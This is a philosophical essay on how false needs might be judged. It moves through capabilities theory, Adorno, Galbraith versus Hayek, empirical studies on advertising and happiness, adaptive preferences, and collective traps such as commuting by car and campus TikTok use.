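Nussbaum begins with the fact that people from very different societies recognise one another as human. They also tell stories about beings who are almost human, such as gods who quarrel and fall in love but cannot die. She asks what such beings lack, and what a person could lose and still live a human life. She uses the answers to list features of human life, including mortality, a body that needs food and shelter, the capacity for pleasure and pain, a helpless infancy, the ability to plan one's life, ties to other people and to nature, and laughter and play.

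She then turns these features into capabilities, which are things a person must be able to do or be to live well. People must be able to eat adequately, move from place to place, and enjoy recreation. She sets two thresholds. A life below the lower one is so impoverished that she would not call it human, while a life between the two is human but not good. She wants governments to bring everyone above the higher threshold.

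Finally, she offers the list for discussion and revises it. Conversations with people in India, for example, led her to change what she had written about bodily integrity. She keeps the items vague so that societies can fill them in differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the economist Amartya Sen, who developed the capabilities approach before her, went further and held that no list is ever complete. Nussbaum answers in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that the approach can support a conception of social justice only if someone specifies a definite set of capabilities. The two demands are compatible, since a definite list can still be revised later.

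### Whether the list describes or evaluates

Nussbaum's list includes play and affiliation but not spite or rivalry, which are also recurring features of human life. People in many societies envy and humiliate each other, and a being with no capacity for spite might seem as strange to us as one who could not die. The yam growers of Ponapea would recognise a suburban driver's wish to outdo his neighbour. Nussbaum must therefore be selecting the recurring features that matter to a good life, not simply describing human life.

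She would not find this embarrassing. In her view, no fact of physiology or psychology could tell us what is essentially human without our ethical judgments about what a full life requires. So the list is an evaluation, although it draws heavily on description. It is also a claim about human essence, but not a prior one, because she reaches it by examining lives and remains ready to change it.

This meets only part of Kontos's demand. Nussbaum's grounds do not depend on any one critic's preferences, since people from other traditions can challenge each item, but they do depend on value judgments. She also cannot count everyone's judgment equally, because she thinks people often adapt their preferences to a lack of options. A woman who has grown used to second-class status, for example, may report that she is content. Nussbaum therefore has to decide whose account of their own life to trust,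 which she can hardly do without some idea of a good life. This is a milder version of the circle that troubled Kontos's inquirer, since Nussbaum treats no single judgment as fixed and can use each to correct the others.

Nussbaum's approach does handle the ascetic better than Macpherson's. She wants people to be able to eat but doesn't want to make them, so someone with plenty of food can still choose to fast. An ascetic could accept much of her list for other people's sake and go on living as before.

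But the same feature makes the list a poor test for false needs. Nussbaum could say that the commuter truly needs some means of transport, and that two hours a day in traffic leave her too little time for friends and recreation. Suppose the town builds a fast railway and she keeps driving. She can now reach work without the car and have her evenings free, so Nussbaum has no objection. The list also does not show that her desire for a newer car is false, because it sets a minimum and does not cover everything worth having.

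Nussbaum later put less weight on human nature. In *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, Kao describes Nussbaum's account of flourishing as Aristotelian but its justification as political rather than metaphysical, on the model of John Rawls. Rawls sought principles of justice that citizens with different views of the good life could accept.

### Lukes and Held on what Macpherson could not see

Macpherson, too, listed the capacities he considered essentially human. In *Democratic Theory* (1973) they were rational understanding, moral judgment and action, aesthetic creation or contemplation, friendship and love, and sometimes religious experience. He wanted to remove whatever stops people from developing them. The political theorist Steven Lukes and the philosopher Virginia Held shared this aim, but they argued that his conception of human nature made him miss obstacles in people's own minds.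 Robert Ballingall's *A Defence of Human Nature in Aristotelian Practical Science* (2010) reconstructs their argument and replies to it.

Lukes described the obstacles as a form of power that works by "falsifying, distorting and reducing" people's understanding of themselves. A woman who grew up believing that a good wife has no ambitions may never pursue any, even if no one stops her. If false needs exist, many of them probably have a similar source, and Macpherson's theory would then fail in the cases where he most needed it.

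Lukes attributed to Macpherson an "onion theory" of the self, the view that peeling away the layers of social influence would reveal an unchanging human core. Lukes thought there was no such core. Anyone who believes in one will sooner or later mistake a product of society for human nature and stop looking for what produced it. Held objected that Macpherson valued shared activities only for what they contribute to each individual's self-development. As Ballingall reads them, both critics thought that such a view leads to egoism, and that an egoist cannot properly judge which relationships stunt people and which help them grow.

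Ballingall replies that Aristotle is a counterexample. Aristotle believed in a human essence and told people to aim at their own excellence, yet scholars widely credit him with a keen sense of how communities shape their members. He could hold both views because he thought of an essence as what a thing does when it flourishes, not as whatever remains when social influence is gone. A tree in the wrong soil is stunted, and we learn what kind of tree it is by seeing it grow in the right soil. Similarly, courage exists only in particular brave acts, which differ between a battlefield and a courtroom. People need practical wisdom, the ability to judge what each situation calls for, and they acquire it through upbringing and practice. Macpherson also held that people realise their essence only in what they do, and that their society limits what they can do.

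Ballingall borrows the philosopher Christopher Toner's distinction between self-centredness and egoism. A self-centred person makes their own excellence the centre of their life, while an egoist cares about others only as far as they contribute to that excellence. Aristotle's good friends are self-centred but not egoists, because they share their ends and each takes part in the other's flourishing. Ballingall concedes that Macpherson has no comparable theory of friendship. But Macpherson did hold that a capacity counts as essentially human only if people can develop it without impeding others, which rules out a talent for humiliating others.

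This is a good answer to the claim that a belief in human nature *must* hide internal obstacles, but a weaker one to the claim that such a belief tends to hide them. Aristotle is supposed to show that an essentialist can avoid mistaking the effects of circumstance for nature, yet he thought that some people were slaves by nature and that women could not get their emotions to obey reason. Ballingall notes this in passing and adds that Macpherson did not agree. But Aristotle was looking at people whose bondage or upbringing had restricted their powers, and he attributed those restrictions to nature. Lukes had warned about this error, and Macpherson had found Hobbes making one of the same kind.

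Ballingall's reply also leaves Kontos's demand unmet. Lukes had objected that Macpherson seemed to value every human capacity and so could not tell real goods from false ones. Ballingall answers that for Macpherson, as for Aristotle, calling a capacity essentially human already implies that it belongs to a good life, which is why the capacity to inflict terrible pain does not qualify. This excludes cruelty, but only by building a value judgment into the definition. Someone who doubts that aesthetic contemplation matters will not change their mind on hearing that it is essentially human in this sense.

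Macpherson also argued, with Isaiah Berlin and Charles Taylor, that the language of value always relies on some conception of human flourishing, and so of human nature. Even if he was right, that would be no reason to prefer his conception to the ascetic's.

### Adorno refuses to sort needs

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno, a colleague of Marcuse's at the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research, wanted to criticise society without a positive account of human nature. In the summer of 1942, exiled members of the institute held a seminar in Los Angeles on needs. They asked whether a centrally planned capitalism could end economic crises and satisfy the masses, and they kept returning to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a rigidly hierarchical society with plenty of everything. The New Left Review's *Introduction to ‘Theory of Needs’* reports that at a preliminary meeting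 in June, which Marcuse attended, Adorno called for a historical understanding of the difference between genuine and false needs. Within about two months, he had apparently decided that critics should not start from that distinction.

Adorno's *Theses on Need*, a short paper for the seminar, argues that natural and social needs do not form separate layers. Locusts would satisfy hunger as a biological drive, but a person raised in Los Angeles also needs food that does not disgust them, and history has shaped what disgusts them. The paper also rejects the division between superficial and deep needs, because the same industry sells both film stars and Beethoven. Adorno concludes that no theory can distinguish right needs from wrong ones a priori, and that nobody can neatly separate what is human in a need from what repression has added.

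Adorno connects this difficulty with class rule. As long as class rule lasts, he writes, "the reproduction of life and its oppression form a unity". The commuter's drive, for example, lets her earn a living and also keeps her dependent on an employer thirty kilometres away, and we cannot divide the journey into a part that serves her and a part that does not. Nevasto (2019), in *The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno*, reads Adorno as denying only that we can judge needs one at a time. On this reading, we can say more about a need once we see how it fits into society as a whole.

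Adorno proposed that society reorganise production to satisfy every need, including the ones capitalism created, instead of sorting true needs from false ones. He expected the needs themselves to change as a result, and thought it absurd that people in a revolutionary society would still call for Campbell's soup or Hedy Lamarr's acting. This is surprisingly confident for someone who had just said that true and false needs are impossible to tell apart. He offered no evidence for this empirical claim about how people would respond to freedom and security, and his examples may reflect only his own tastes.

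Still, the proposal has the advantage that people's needs can be met without anyone judging them first. Adorno says that worries about whether needs are legitimate arise when official boards try to classify them. Such a board, he jokes, would hand out part of a hungry man's bread ration in Gershwin records, on the principle that man does not live by bread alone. He would rather begin with the suffering of most people on earth. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), he still held that "the need to lend a voice to suffering is a condition of all truth".

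### What calling suffering bad commits one to

Starting from suffering may not free Adorno from needing a theory of human nature, because calling something bad may require an idea of what would be good. Freyenhagen, in *No easy way out*, gives the example of a sculpture, which it seems we cannot call bad without some idea of a good one. Movahedi (2025), in *New Normativity and the Normativity of the New in Adorno*, argues that any critique involves normative judgments and so assumes some understanding of the good, without which Adorno could describe or explain society but not criticise it.

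Adorno's defenders dispute the "therefore". Freyenhagen (2024), in *Misinterpreting Negativism*, separates three claims that readers attribute to Adorno. Epistemic negativism is the claim that we can know what is bad without knowing what is good, as we might know illness without knowing what health is. Substantive negativism is the claim that our social world is fundamentally bad. Metaethical negativism is the claim that knowledge of the bad is enough to justify the criticisms we base on it. Movahedi would have to reject metaethical negativism.

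O'Connor, in *Interests without history*, objects that if people have morally relevant interests, they have a standard for what is good for them as well as for what is bad. Torture is wrong partly because it violates those interests. O'Connor is right that judging something bad implies some standard. Someone who calls a toothache bad is committed to thinking that it would be better to be without it. But this standard covers only a very small part of the good. Judging pain, unlike judging sculpture, does not require an idea of perfection. A person can call a toothache bad without having an idea of the perfect mouth, let alone of a flourishing life.

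"Suffering is bad" is a value judgment, like Marcuse's judgment that human life is worth living, and not a claim about human essence. A dog's pain is bad too, and we can see that without settling what dogs are for or how they differ from people. To use the judgment, a critic also needs empirical claims about what makes people suffer and how to recognise it. Dumbadze, in *The Changeability of Needs, the Tenuous Perseverance of Love*, points to one such claim in the *Theses*, that needs change through history but suffering and satisfaction remain bodily. The critic needs a model of the chooser only when inferring suffering from choices, for example by treating resignations as evidence that a job is miserable.

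This gives the critic a usable standard that is not objectionably prior, but it may not be enough for Adorno's purposes. Nevasto points out a dilemma. If suffering means hunger, cold and illness, Adorno's position becomes a kind of humanitarianism, and he would have to be satisfied with any capitalism that fed and housed everyone, which he plainly would not be. If suffering includes every sort of anguish, it also includes the distress of people who hate living next to foreigners, and Adorno cannot want a society to satisfy such needs without limit. The critic needs a further value judgment, most plausibly about justice, to discount their distress.

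The hardest case is Huxley's novel, where hardly anybody suffers. Nevasto recounts that Adorno, in his later essay on the book, defended its cheerful heroine Lenina against Huxley's suggestion that her happiness is worthless. Yet Adorno did not think a society like hers was good. As domination, in Kontos's sense, becomes more pleasant, a critic will find less suffering. Adorno sometimes speaks of unconscious suffering, but if contented people show none of the signs Kontos looked for, such as troubled sleep, a critic who says they suffer unconsciously is making an assumption about what they are missing.

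Nevasto thinks that Adorno makes an assumption of this kind. On his reconstruction, human beings have a potential, specific to their species, to treat themselves and their activities as conscious ends. Capitalism uses them largely as means, and Adorno attributes their anguish to this denial of their potential. Nevasto doesn't think this requires a fixed picture of humanity, because we learn what is essential to a living thing by studying what it does, and insisting that its essence could never change adds nothing. He may well be right about what Adorno's critique presupposes. But this is still a claim about human essence, close to Kontos and Macpherson's claims about free, creative activity, and showing that a critique depends on it is not a reason to believe it.

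*A whole lot of misery* (Freyenhagen, 2017) tries to assume less about human nature. It reads Adorno as an Aristotelian who uses only the theory's account of the bad, guided by many kinds of badness rather than by one idea of flourishing. On this reading, Adorno still judges what is bad by reference to the human form of life, and calls some treatment of people inhuman. That seems closer to a claim about human essence than the remark about toothache was, because "inhuman" has to mean more than "painful" for a critic to apply it to a painless wrong.

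If the traffic gives the commuter headaches and keeps her awake, a critic can call the drive bad on her doctor's evidence, without any view about what she is for. If she enjoys the drive and arrives home rested and cheerful, the critic can still object to what the road does to other people. But to say that the drive is bad for *her*, the critic would have to name something she is missing and explain why she ought to want it.

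## Judging a need by where it came from

A critic who can't say what a contented person is missing might instead ask how that person came to want what she has. If somebody planted the want in her, or if she developed it only because she had nothing better, the critic could perhaps call it false without describing a good life. Marcuse's origin test worked this way, and he held that imposed needs stay imposed however much people identify with them.

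In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1998) made a similar argument about a whole economy. Economists usually justified rising production by saying that people wanted the goods. Galbraith replied that this justification fails if production creates the wants. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots or orange squash the next. Finding him these goods would deserve applause. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and every attempt to satisfy them made them worse, he might wonder whether to keep seeking goods or to get rid of some of the demons.

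Galbraith thought rich societies were in this second position. Consumption spreads by example, because people come to want what their neighbours buy. Producers also create wants on purpose through advertising, which cost about $110 billion in the United States in 1987. Wants therefore depend on the process that satisfies them, which Galbraith called the dependence effect. He concluded that higher production may not leave people better off, since they also have more wants to satisfy. If people would not want a product at all without advertising, he counted its utility without the advertising as zero.

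Another of Galbraith's comparisons shows a gap in his argument. A kind man collects money for more hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The hospital deserves no thanks for treating these patients, but a pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed as badly as anyone else, no matter who broke it. Similarly, Galbraith may be right that producers deserve no credit for satisfying wants they created, but those wants could still be urgent.

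He had a separate reason for thinking they are not. A hungry man does not need an advertisement to tell him to eat, so advertisers can sway only people who are already far from physical want. This is true of hunger, but many people with high blood pressure learn from a doctor that they need treatment, and their need is just as real.

### Hayek's taste for novels

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 in "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'", an article that DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. Hayek agreed that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them. He thought the innate wants were probably only food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. It doesn't follow that the learned wants are unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope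 did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach a taste for poetry, and few people think that makes poetry worthless to the pupils.

This refutes the view, which DiLorenzo attributes to Galbraith, that a want must be innate to matter. Galbraith did write that urgent wants must be "original with" the person who has them. But he also allowed that wants can have bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins and still be worth satisfying, as long as the process of satisfying them does not create them. Hayek's example works against this narrower claim too, because writers and publishers create the demand for novels. Galbraith also asked whether people can want a new breakfast cereal very much if a company has to spend so much to make them want it. But spending a lot to create a want doesn't show that the want is unimportant, since schools spend a great deal to make children want poetry.

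Hayek then considered the suggestion that producers determine what people want. He said that each producer tries to, but so do many others, and consumers also watch their neighbours and choose what they like best. The producers' uncoordinated efforts are only one part of the environment that shapes taste. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine what consumers will want.

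The concession suggests that a want is suspect if somebody else controlled how it arose. By that test, a love of Trollope in one of Hayek's schoolchildren is more suspect than the commuter's desire for the new car she bought on credit. The pupil has one teacher, a fixed reading list and no way to leave, while the commuter had a dozen manufacturers competing for her attention. People trust the teacher because they think that reading is good for children, or that the children will later be glad of it, and neither reason is about control.

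Hayek also doubted that emulation proves much. He recalled Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. He was willing to call this misguided, but it did not show that they had more income than they could use wisely, because they still needed the food. Likewise, the commuter may have bought her car to impress the neighbours while needing the money for something else.

### Advertising and life satisfaction

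Part of Galbraith's case can be tested. If advertising mainly creates wants, people should be no more satisfied, and perhaps less, after it expands. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in survey answers from slightly over 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their lives on a four-point scale, from "not at all" to "very" satisfied. The study compared each country with itself over time to see whether satisfaction changed after advertising spending did. It adjusted for national income, unemployment, personal characteristics such as age, marriage and education, and anything that affected all the countries in a given year.

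Satisfaction was lower after advertising had risen. Michel and colleagues estimate that doubling a country's advertising, measured over the three previous years, goes with a fall of 3 percent, or 0.09 points on the scale. Their coefficient on the natural logarithm of spending is −0.097 (standard error 0.036), and doubling spending raises its logarithm by 0.69, so the fall is closer to 0.07 points, or 2.3 percent. That is still about two-fifths of the gap they found between married and unmarried people. National income also had a stronger positive link with satisfaction once they accounted for advertising. This would make sense if growth benefits people and the advertising that comes with it offsets some of the benefit, much as Galbraith feared.

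Michel and colleagues say that the data don't allow a strict causal reading, though they checked whether satisfaction predicted later advertising and found no sign that it did. When they split the period in two, using only the non-transition countries, mostly in western Europe, the estimate for each half was negative but not statistically significant. They regard the similar size of the estimates as the more relevant check, since smaller samples give less precise results. A bigger problem is that the negative effect came from newspapers and magazines, while the estimate for television was positive, though not significantly so. If advertising makes people unhappy by filling them with desires they can't satisfy, it is hard to see why television would be an exception.

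Later research points the other way. Griffith, Lee and Yalcinkaya (2022) studied 34 countries over nine years in *Understanding the relationship between advertising spending and happiness at the country level*. They found that people tended to be more satisfied where advertising spending per head was higher, and that lax regulation weakened the link, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M Professor Finds Correlation Between Advertising And Happiness* (2022). Wiles, Janani and colleagues (2024) also found a positive relationship between advertising spending and life satisfaction in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Relationship Between National-Level Per Capita Advertising Expenditure*. They followed 76 countries from 2006 to 2019 and, like Michel and colleagues, compared each country with itself over time. Their experiments suggest that advertising helps by making people less uncertain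 about what is on sale. It can also make them more materialistic, which weakens the benefit and in some situations reverses it.

The period Wiles and colleagues studied overlaps the earlier European one by only six years, so both results could be right about their own time and place. Together they don't support a general claim that advertising makes people less satisfied. They also can't show whether any particular want is false, and a measure of satisfaction wouldn't detect a want that does someone no good if she is content with it.

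### What an origin can show

Griffith defends advertising with the example of a firm that wants to reach people with dandruff to sell them dandruff shampoo. These customers want the shampoo because of the advertisement, but they already had the need, and the shampoo serves it. Other people may want a useless tonic because of an advertisement too. Since advertising can produce both wants, a critic who condemns a want only because of its cause commits the genetic fallacy.

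The origin of a want can still be useful evidence. If someone wants a thing, that is normally some reason to think it would do her good, because people learn from experience what suits them. That reason disappears if she wants it only because a seller kept repeating its name, since the seller would have done so whether or not it suited her. The critic should then be less confident that the thing serves her, but this isn't evidence that it fails to serve her. A hypnotist who made her want to give up smoking, for example, would have done her a favour. To judge a want by its origin, the critic needs an account of which origins are bad.

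### Elster's fox

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fable poses a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, although he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster called this kind of change in what someone wants adaptive preference formation.

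Marcuse and Galbraith worried about manipulation, but nobody manipulates the fox. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant an unconscious reaction to the painful tension of wanting what one can't have. He contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires. A runner whose knees give out might take up swimming and work at it until she loves it. Like the fox, she ends up wanting what she can get, but she knows what she did and why.

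Elster also had to separate adaptation from learning. A woman who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have adapted to her surroundings, or she may have discovered what cities have to offer. He suggested checking whether the change reverses. If she goes back to her village and soon prefers it again, she had probably adapted, because preferences that come from learning tend to last.

It is not obvious why an unconscious process should discredit a want. Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but finds his explanation lacking. Colburn attributes the problem to covert influence, in which the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference and so has not decided on it for herself. The fox, for example, could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he admitted that his only evidence was that he couldn't reach them.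 Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues instead that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. The fox's preferences are incoherent because he presumably still likes the same grapes when they hang lower.

Neither explanation requires a claim about human essence. Elster's test combines an empirical claim about how people cope with frustration with a value judgment that people should choose their own preferences. Philosophers have challenged this combination. Sandven's *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) denies that adapting one's desires to what is possible is fundamentally incompatible with being autonomous and rational. *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, a 2003 article in *The Monist*, adds that people can also compromise their autonomy on purpose, by training themselves to accept oppression.

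A more basic limitation is that Elster's test concerns how the fox came to think the grapes were sour, which doesn't settle whether they were.

### Christman asks the person

The American philosopher John Christman lets the person herself judge where her desire came from. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed that a desire is her own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must reflect with at least minimal rationality and without deceiving herself, and her ability to reflect must be unimpaired. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire in light of its history. She doesn't have to like that history, as long as she would not disown the desire because of it.

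Christman's account handles Hayek's example of novels well. Someone who learns that a persistent teacher gave him his taste for Trollope will probably be grateful. If the commuter learns that the advertisement for her car was aimed at people worried about their careers, she might be annoyed and lose interest in the car, or she might laugh and keep it. Christman can judge these wants differently without deciding whether novels are better than cars.

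Whatever produced a want may also have produced the person's approval of it. Marcuse took this as a reason to discount that approval for now. Christman discounts it only when something has impaired the person's reflection, so he has to say what counts as impairment. Terror, exhaustion and lies about the facts are fairly safe examples. A strict upbringing is harder to classify, since every upbringing teaches children to question some things and not others. A critic who singles out the upbringings that lead people to accept bad lives is again relying on a view of the good life.

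Without that addition, Christman needs only a model of the chooser, in which a want is really someone's own if she would not reject it under decent conditions. But a want can be someone's own and still harm her. A climber might know exactly how she came to want to climb without oxygen, endorse every step of that process, and die on the mountain. This is an objection to using Christman's test to find false needs, though not to his own use of it, which was to explain autonomy.

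### Starting from what a person lacks

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) starts from the person's good. She argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and she uses her list of capabilities to identify them. She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but something women have to put up with. Vasanti eventually left her husband and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

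Vasanti had adapted her idea of what she was entitled to, but she was not much like the fox, because she never decided that being hit was fine. Elster's test would be hard to apply to her, while Nussbaum can say straight away that she lacked bodily integrity, which everyone should have. The origin of Vasanti's attitude mainly helps explain how she could put up with lacking it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the American philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences more explicitly. They are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that don't promote it, and likely to change under better conditions. Khader wants people from different cultures to work out a minimal account of flourishing together. She also warns development workers against assuming that poor women have adapted their preferences whenever they go along with an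 unfair custom. Many know what they are missing and have given it up for something they need more.

The origin of a preference is one of Khader's conditions, but the judgment that the preference is bad for the person rests mainly on the first condition, which requires an account of what people need to flourish. For food and safety, the account could consist of empirical claims about human bodies and the judgment that health matters. For other goods, it looks more like a claim about human essence, although, like Nussbaum's, it would be open to revision and so not prior.

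### A woman who eats less than her brothers

Suppose a young woman lives with her parents and two brothers. Her mother serves the brothers first, and the daughter takes what is left. She says that she isn't very hungry and that men need more. A nurse finds that she is anaemic because she eats too little.

To judge her case, Elster would need to know her history. If she used to ask for more, her mother kept refusing, and the wish faded without her noticing, she is like the fox. If she decided at fifteen that quarrels at the table were worse than hunger and trained herself not to mind being hungry, that is character planning, which Elster accepts, although it looks like the self-taught resignation described in *The Monist*. If her parents told her from infancy that girls need less, she may never have had a wish to give up, and it is unclear whether she adapted to a shortage or just believed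 them. Her family could find out a little more by serving plenty of food and seeing whether she starts to eat as much as her brothers.

Christman would ask her to consider this history. If she is furious that her family taught her to ignore her own hunger, the preference is not really hers. But she might say that the women in her family have always looked after the men this way, and that she is proud to do the same. Unless something has impaired her reflection, Christman has to accept that answer, even though she is anaemic. A critic who blamed her upbringing would need a reason to distrust this lesson but not her love for her brothers, which the same upbringing taught her.

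Nussbaum and Khader would begin with the nurse's report and judge the woman's preference bad for her because it leaves her malnourished, whether it came from fading desire or deliberate training, or dated from infancy. Khader would still want to know whether the woman secretly wants more and keeps quiet to avoid a beating. If so, she hasn't adapted, and her family's treatment of her should change.

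If the nurse had instead found her healthy, because she is smaller than her brothers and needs less food, Nussbaum and Khader would no longer have grounds to call her malnourished. They might still object to what the order of serving teaches her about her place in the family. Elster and Christman would have no reason to change their verdicts, since her history is the same.

Nussbaum and Khader have the better test for this case. Whether a small meal is good for the woman depends on what it does to her body, and a doctor can establish that without knowing why she accepts it. Her history matters more for deciding how to help. If she believes that women need less iron than men, the nurse can correct her. But if she is avoiding a quarrel, information about iron won't help much.

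### When adapting makes sense

Most people adapt their preferences to their options, and few of them regret it. A child who wanted to be an astronaut becomes a happy electrician, and someone in a small town falls in love with one of the few single people there. In "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009), the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that many of the preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He judged such preferences by whether the person endorses them on reflection. This test is sensible for the electrician but less reassuring for the young woman, because she may also endorse her small meals.

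Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say they would not want a cure. Others often attribute this to adaptation, as if a deaf person who is content with being deaf must be like the fox. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) that people in general are content with features of themselves they never had the chance to choose, and nobody takes that alone as a sign that something has gone wrong. In her view, critics who treat disabled people's contentment differently are already assuming that disability is bad for them, which is what is in dispute.

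The same reply, that the nurse merely assumes anaemia is bad, is less convincing as a defence of unequal meals. Anaemia makes people tired and breathless, and the young woman can dislike this without changing her mind about her brothers. Vasanti, too, thought the abuse was bad while she put up with it. A deaf woman who enjoys her life may have no complaint of this kind, or may complain mostly about how hearing people treat her. She and the young woman both grew up without something and came not to want it, so the origin of their preferences can't explain why a doctor should try to change the young woman's mind but not the deaf woman's.

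## Judging a need by the social arrangement it keeps in place

Marcuse judges a need by what satisfying it perpetuates, and one commuter's car perpetuates almost nothing. She does need the car, given that everyone else drives. But her need may still be part of an arrangement that she and all the other drivers have reason to reject.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a smaller case of this kind in *Goods that people buy but wish did not exist* (2024). He imagines someone who would rather go to a party than skip it, because staying away might offend her friends, but who would be happiest if the host cancelled. If all the guests feel this way, they will all go. None of them is making a mistake, and persuading one guest to stay home would only make her worse off.

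### Giving up the car alone or together

Suppose all the commuters in a city have the same tastes, and a number measures how well off each one is. If everyone drives, each gets 2. If everyone uses good public transport, each gets 3. Someone without a car gets 0 if everyone else drives, because the bus company has cut its routes and the shops have moved to the ring road. A lone driver in a city built for public transport gets 1, because she can hardly find anywhere to park or refuel.

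In the city of drivers, a commuter who gives up her car alone sees her payoff fall from 2 to 0, so she would want compensation of 2. If everyone gave up their cars together, her payoff would rise from 2 to 3, so she would pay up to 1 for that change. Her tastes are the same in both cases. An economist who asked only how much compensation she would want for giving up her car alone would conclude that cars are worth 2 to each commuter, and would miss that they would all prefer to switch to trains together.

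Neither pattern changes by itself, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch. Moving from one to the other can also leave people worse off for a while. If the payoffs change in proportion to the number of drivers, drivers and passengers each get 1.5 when half the city drives, which is less than the 2 they started with. Until that point, anyone who switches loses. Residents who all want the trains might therefore oppose every small step towards them.

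### Paying to leave TikTok

The economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern in social media. By their definition, a person is in a trap when she is better off using a free product than going without it while others use it, but would be better off still if nobody used it. Both can be true only if other people's use harms those who go without.

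The experiment ran online in summer 2023 with more than a thousand American college students. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who considered three ways of deactivating their accounts for four weeks. In the first, a student would leave while everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also offer the other participating students at her university money to leave. In the third, she would choose whether all of them, including her, left or stayed.

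For each case, students chose repeatedly between deactivation and various sums of money, which narrowed down how much leaving or staying was worth to them. To discourage exaggeration, the researchers said that a computer would set the payment and that only students willing to accept less would get the offer. A student who asked for more than she wanted could therefore lose the deal without raising her pay.

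*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages from the published article. Users wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram. They wanted $39 and $37 if others would be asked to leave too. They would pay $24 to have everyone leave TikTok and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, as did 83 percent of the students who didn't use TikTok.

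To check whether students just disliked technology companies or other people's phones, the researchers put the same questions to users of map apps. These users wanted to keep their apps even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up, and only 5 percent of respondents said they would rather live in a world without map apps. Users who wished Instagram or TikTok did not exist most often said they stayed because they feared missing out.

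### How far to trust the sums

The third choice matters most, and students had the least reason to take it seriously. The researchers told them that a mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. The survey company's panel included, on average, about 7 percent of undergraduates at these colleges. No university reached the threshold, and Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their approach may have bordered on deception. In the researchers' defence, students in the Instagram group put the chance of success at 45 percent on average, and the valuations of those who thought it more likely were no less negative.

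The most attached users may also have stayed out of the study. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. This suggests that the study overstates how common the trap is, but it is not evidence that the trap doesn't exist.

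More strangely, the ranking of the two platforms depends on the question. More users would pay to have TikTok removed from campus than to have Instagram removed, but only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. The first question covers one campus for four weeks, and the second covers the whole world permanently. That might explain a difference in the totals, but it doesn't obviously explain the reversal. The experiment is good evidence that many students are trapped, but weaker evidence about which app traps more of them.

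The averages also hide disagreement. The median Instagram user would have wanted $10 to accept a campus without it, so not everybody has reason to reject the arrangement. By this test, a student who is glad Instagram exists has no false need, even if her posts make her neighbour feel left out.

### When people would want the app back

The TikTok averages and the car payoffs show a difference between the two traps. A campus without TikTok counts as zero in the dollar figures. A student who left alone would lose $55 on top of the $24 she already loses, for a total of $79. The last row is based on the assumption that almost everyone offered money to leave would accept.

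| Situation | Car example | Average TikTok user |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has it | 2 | −$24 |
| Everyone but her has it | 0 | −$79 |
| Nobody has it | 3 | $0 |
| Only she has it | 1 | $39 |

Nobody wants a car in the city built for trains, so that need disappears with the arrangement, but the average student would still want TikTok on the campus without it. The TikTok case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each student does better by using the app whatever the others do, and all of them end up worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may enjoy being among the few with access, or may want the app for information and not much like socialising on it.

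The remedy therefore differs. Once commuters coordinate on taking the train, they will keep taking it without being made to, but students who agreed to quit TikTok would each be tempted to go back. A critic can still tell the students that they would be better off if nobody used it, but can't say that they want it only because everyone else has it.

### Bigger houses and better schools

People judge some goods by comparison, so those who go without them are harmed. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in 1976. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, shows how they differ from other goods by offering a choice between two worlds. In one, you have a house of 4,000 square feet and everyone else has 6,000. In the other, you have 3,000 and they have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most choose four weeks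 of holiday when others have six over two weeks when others have one.

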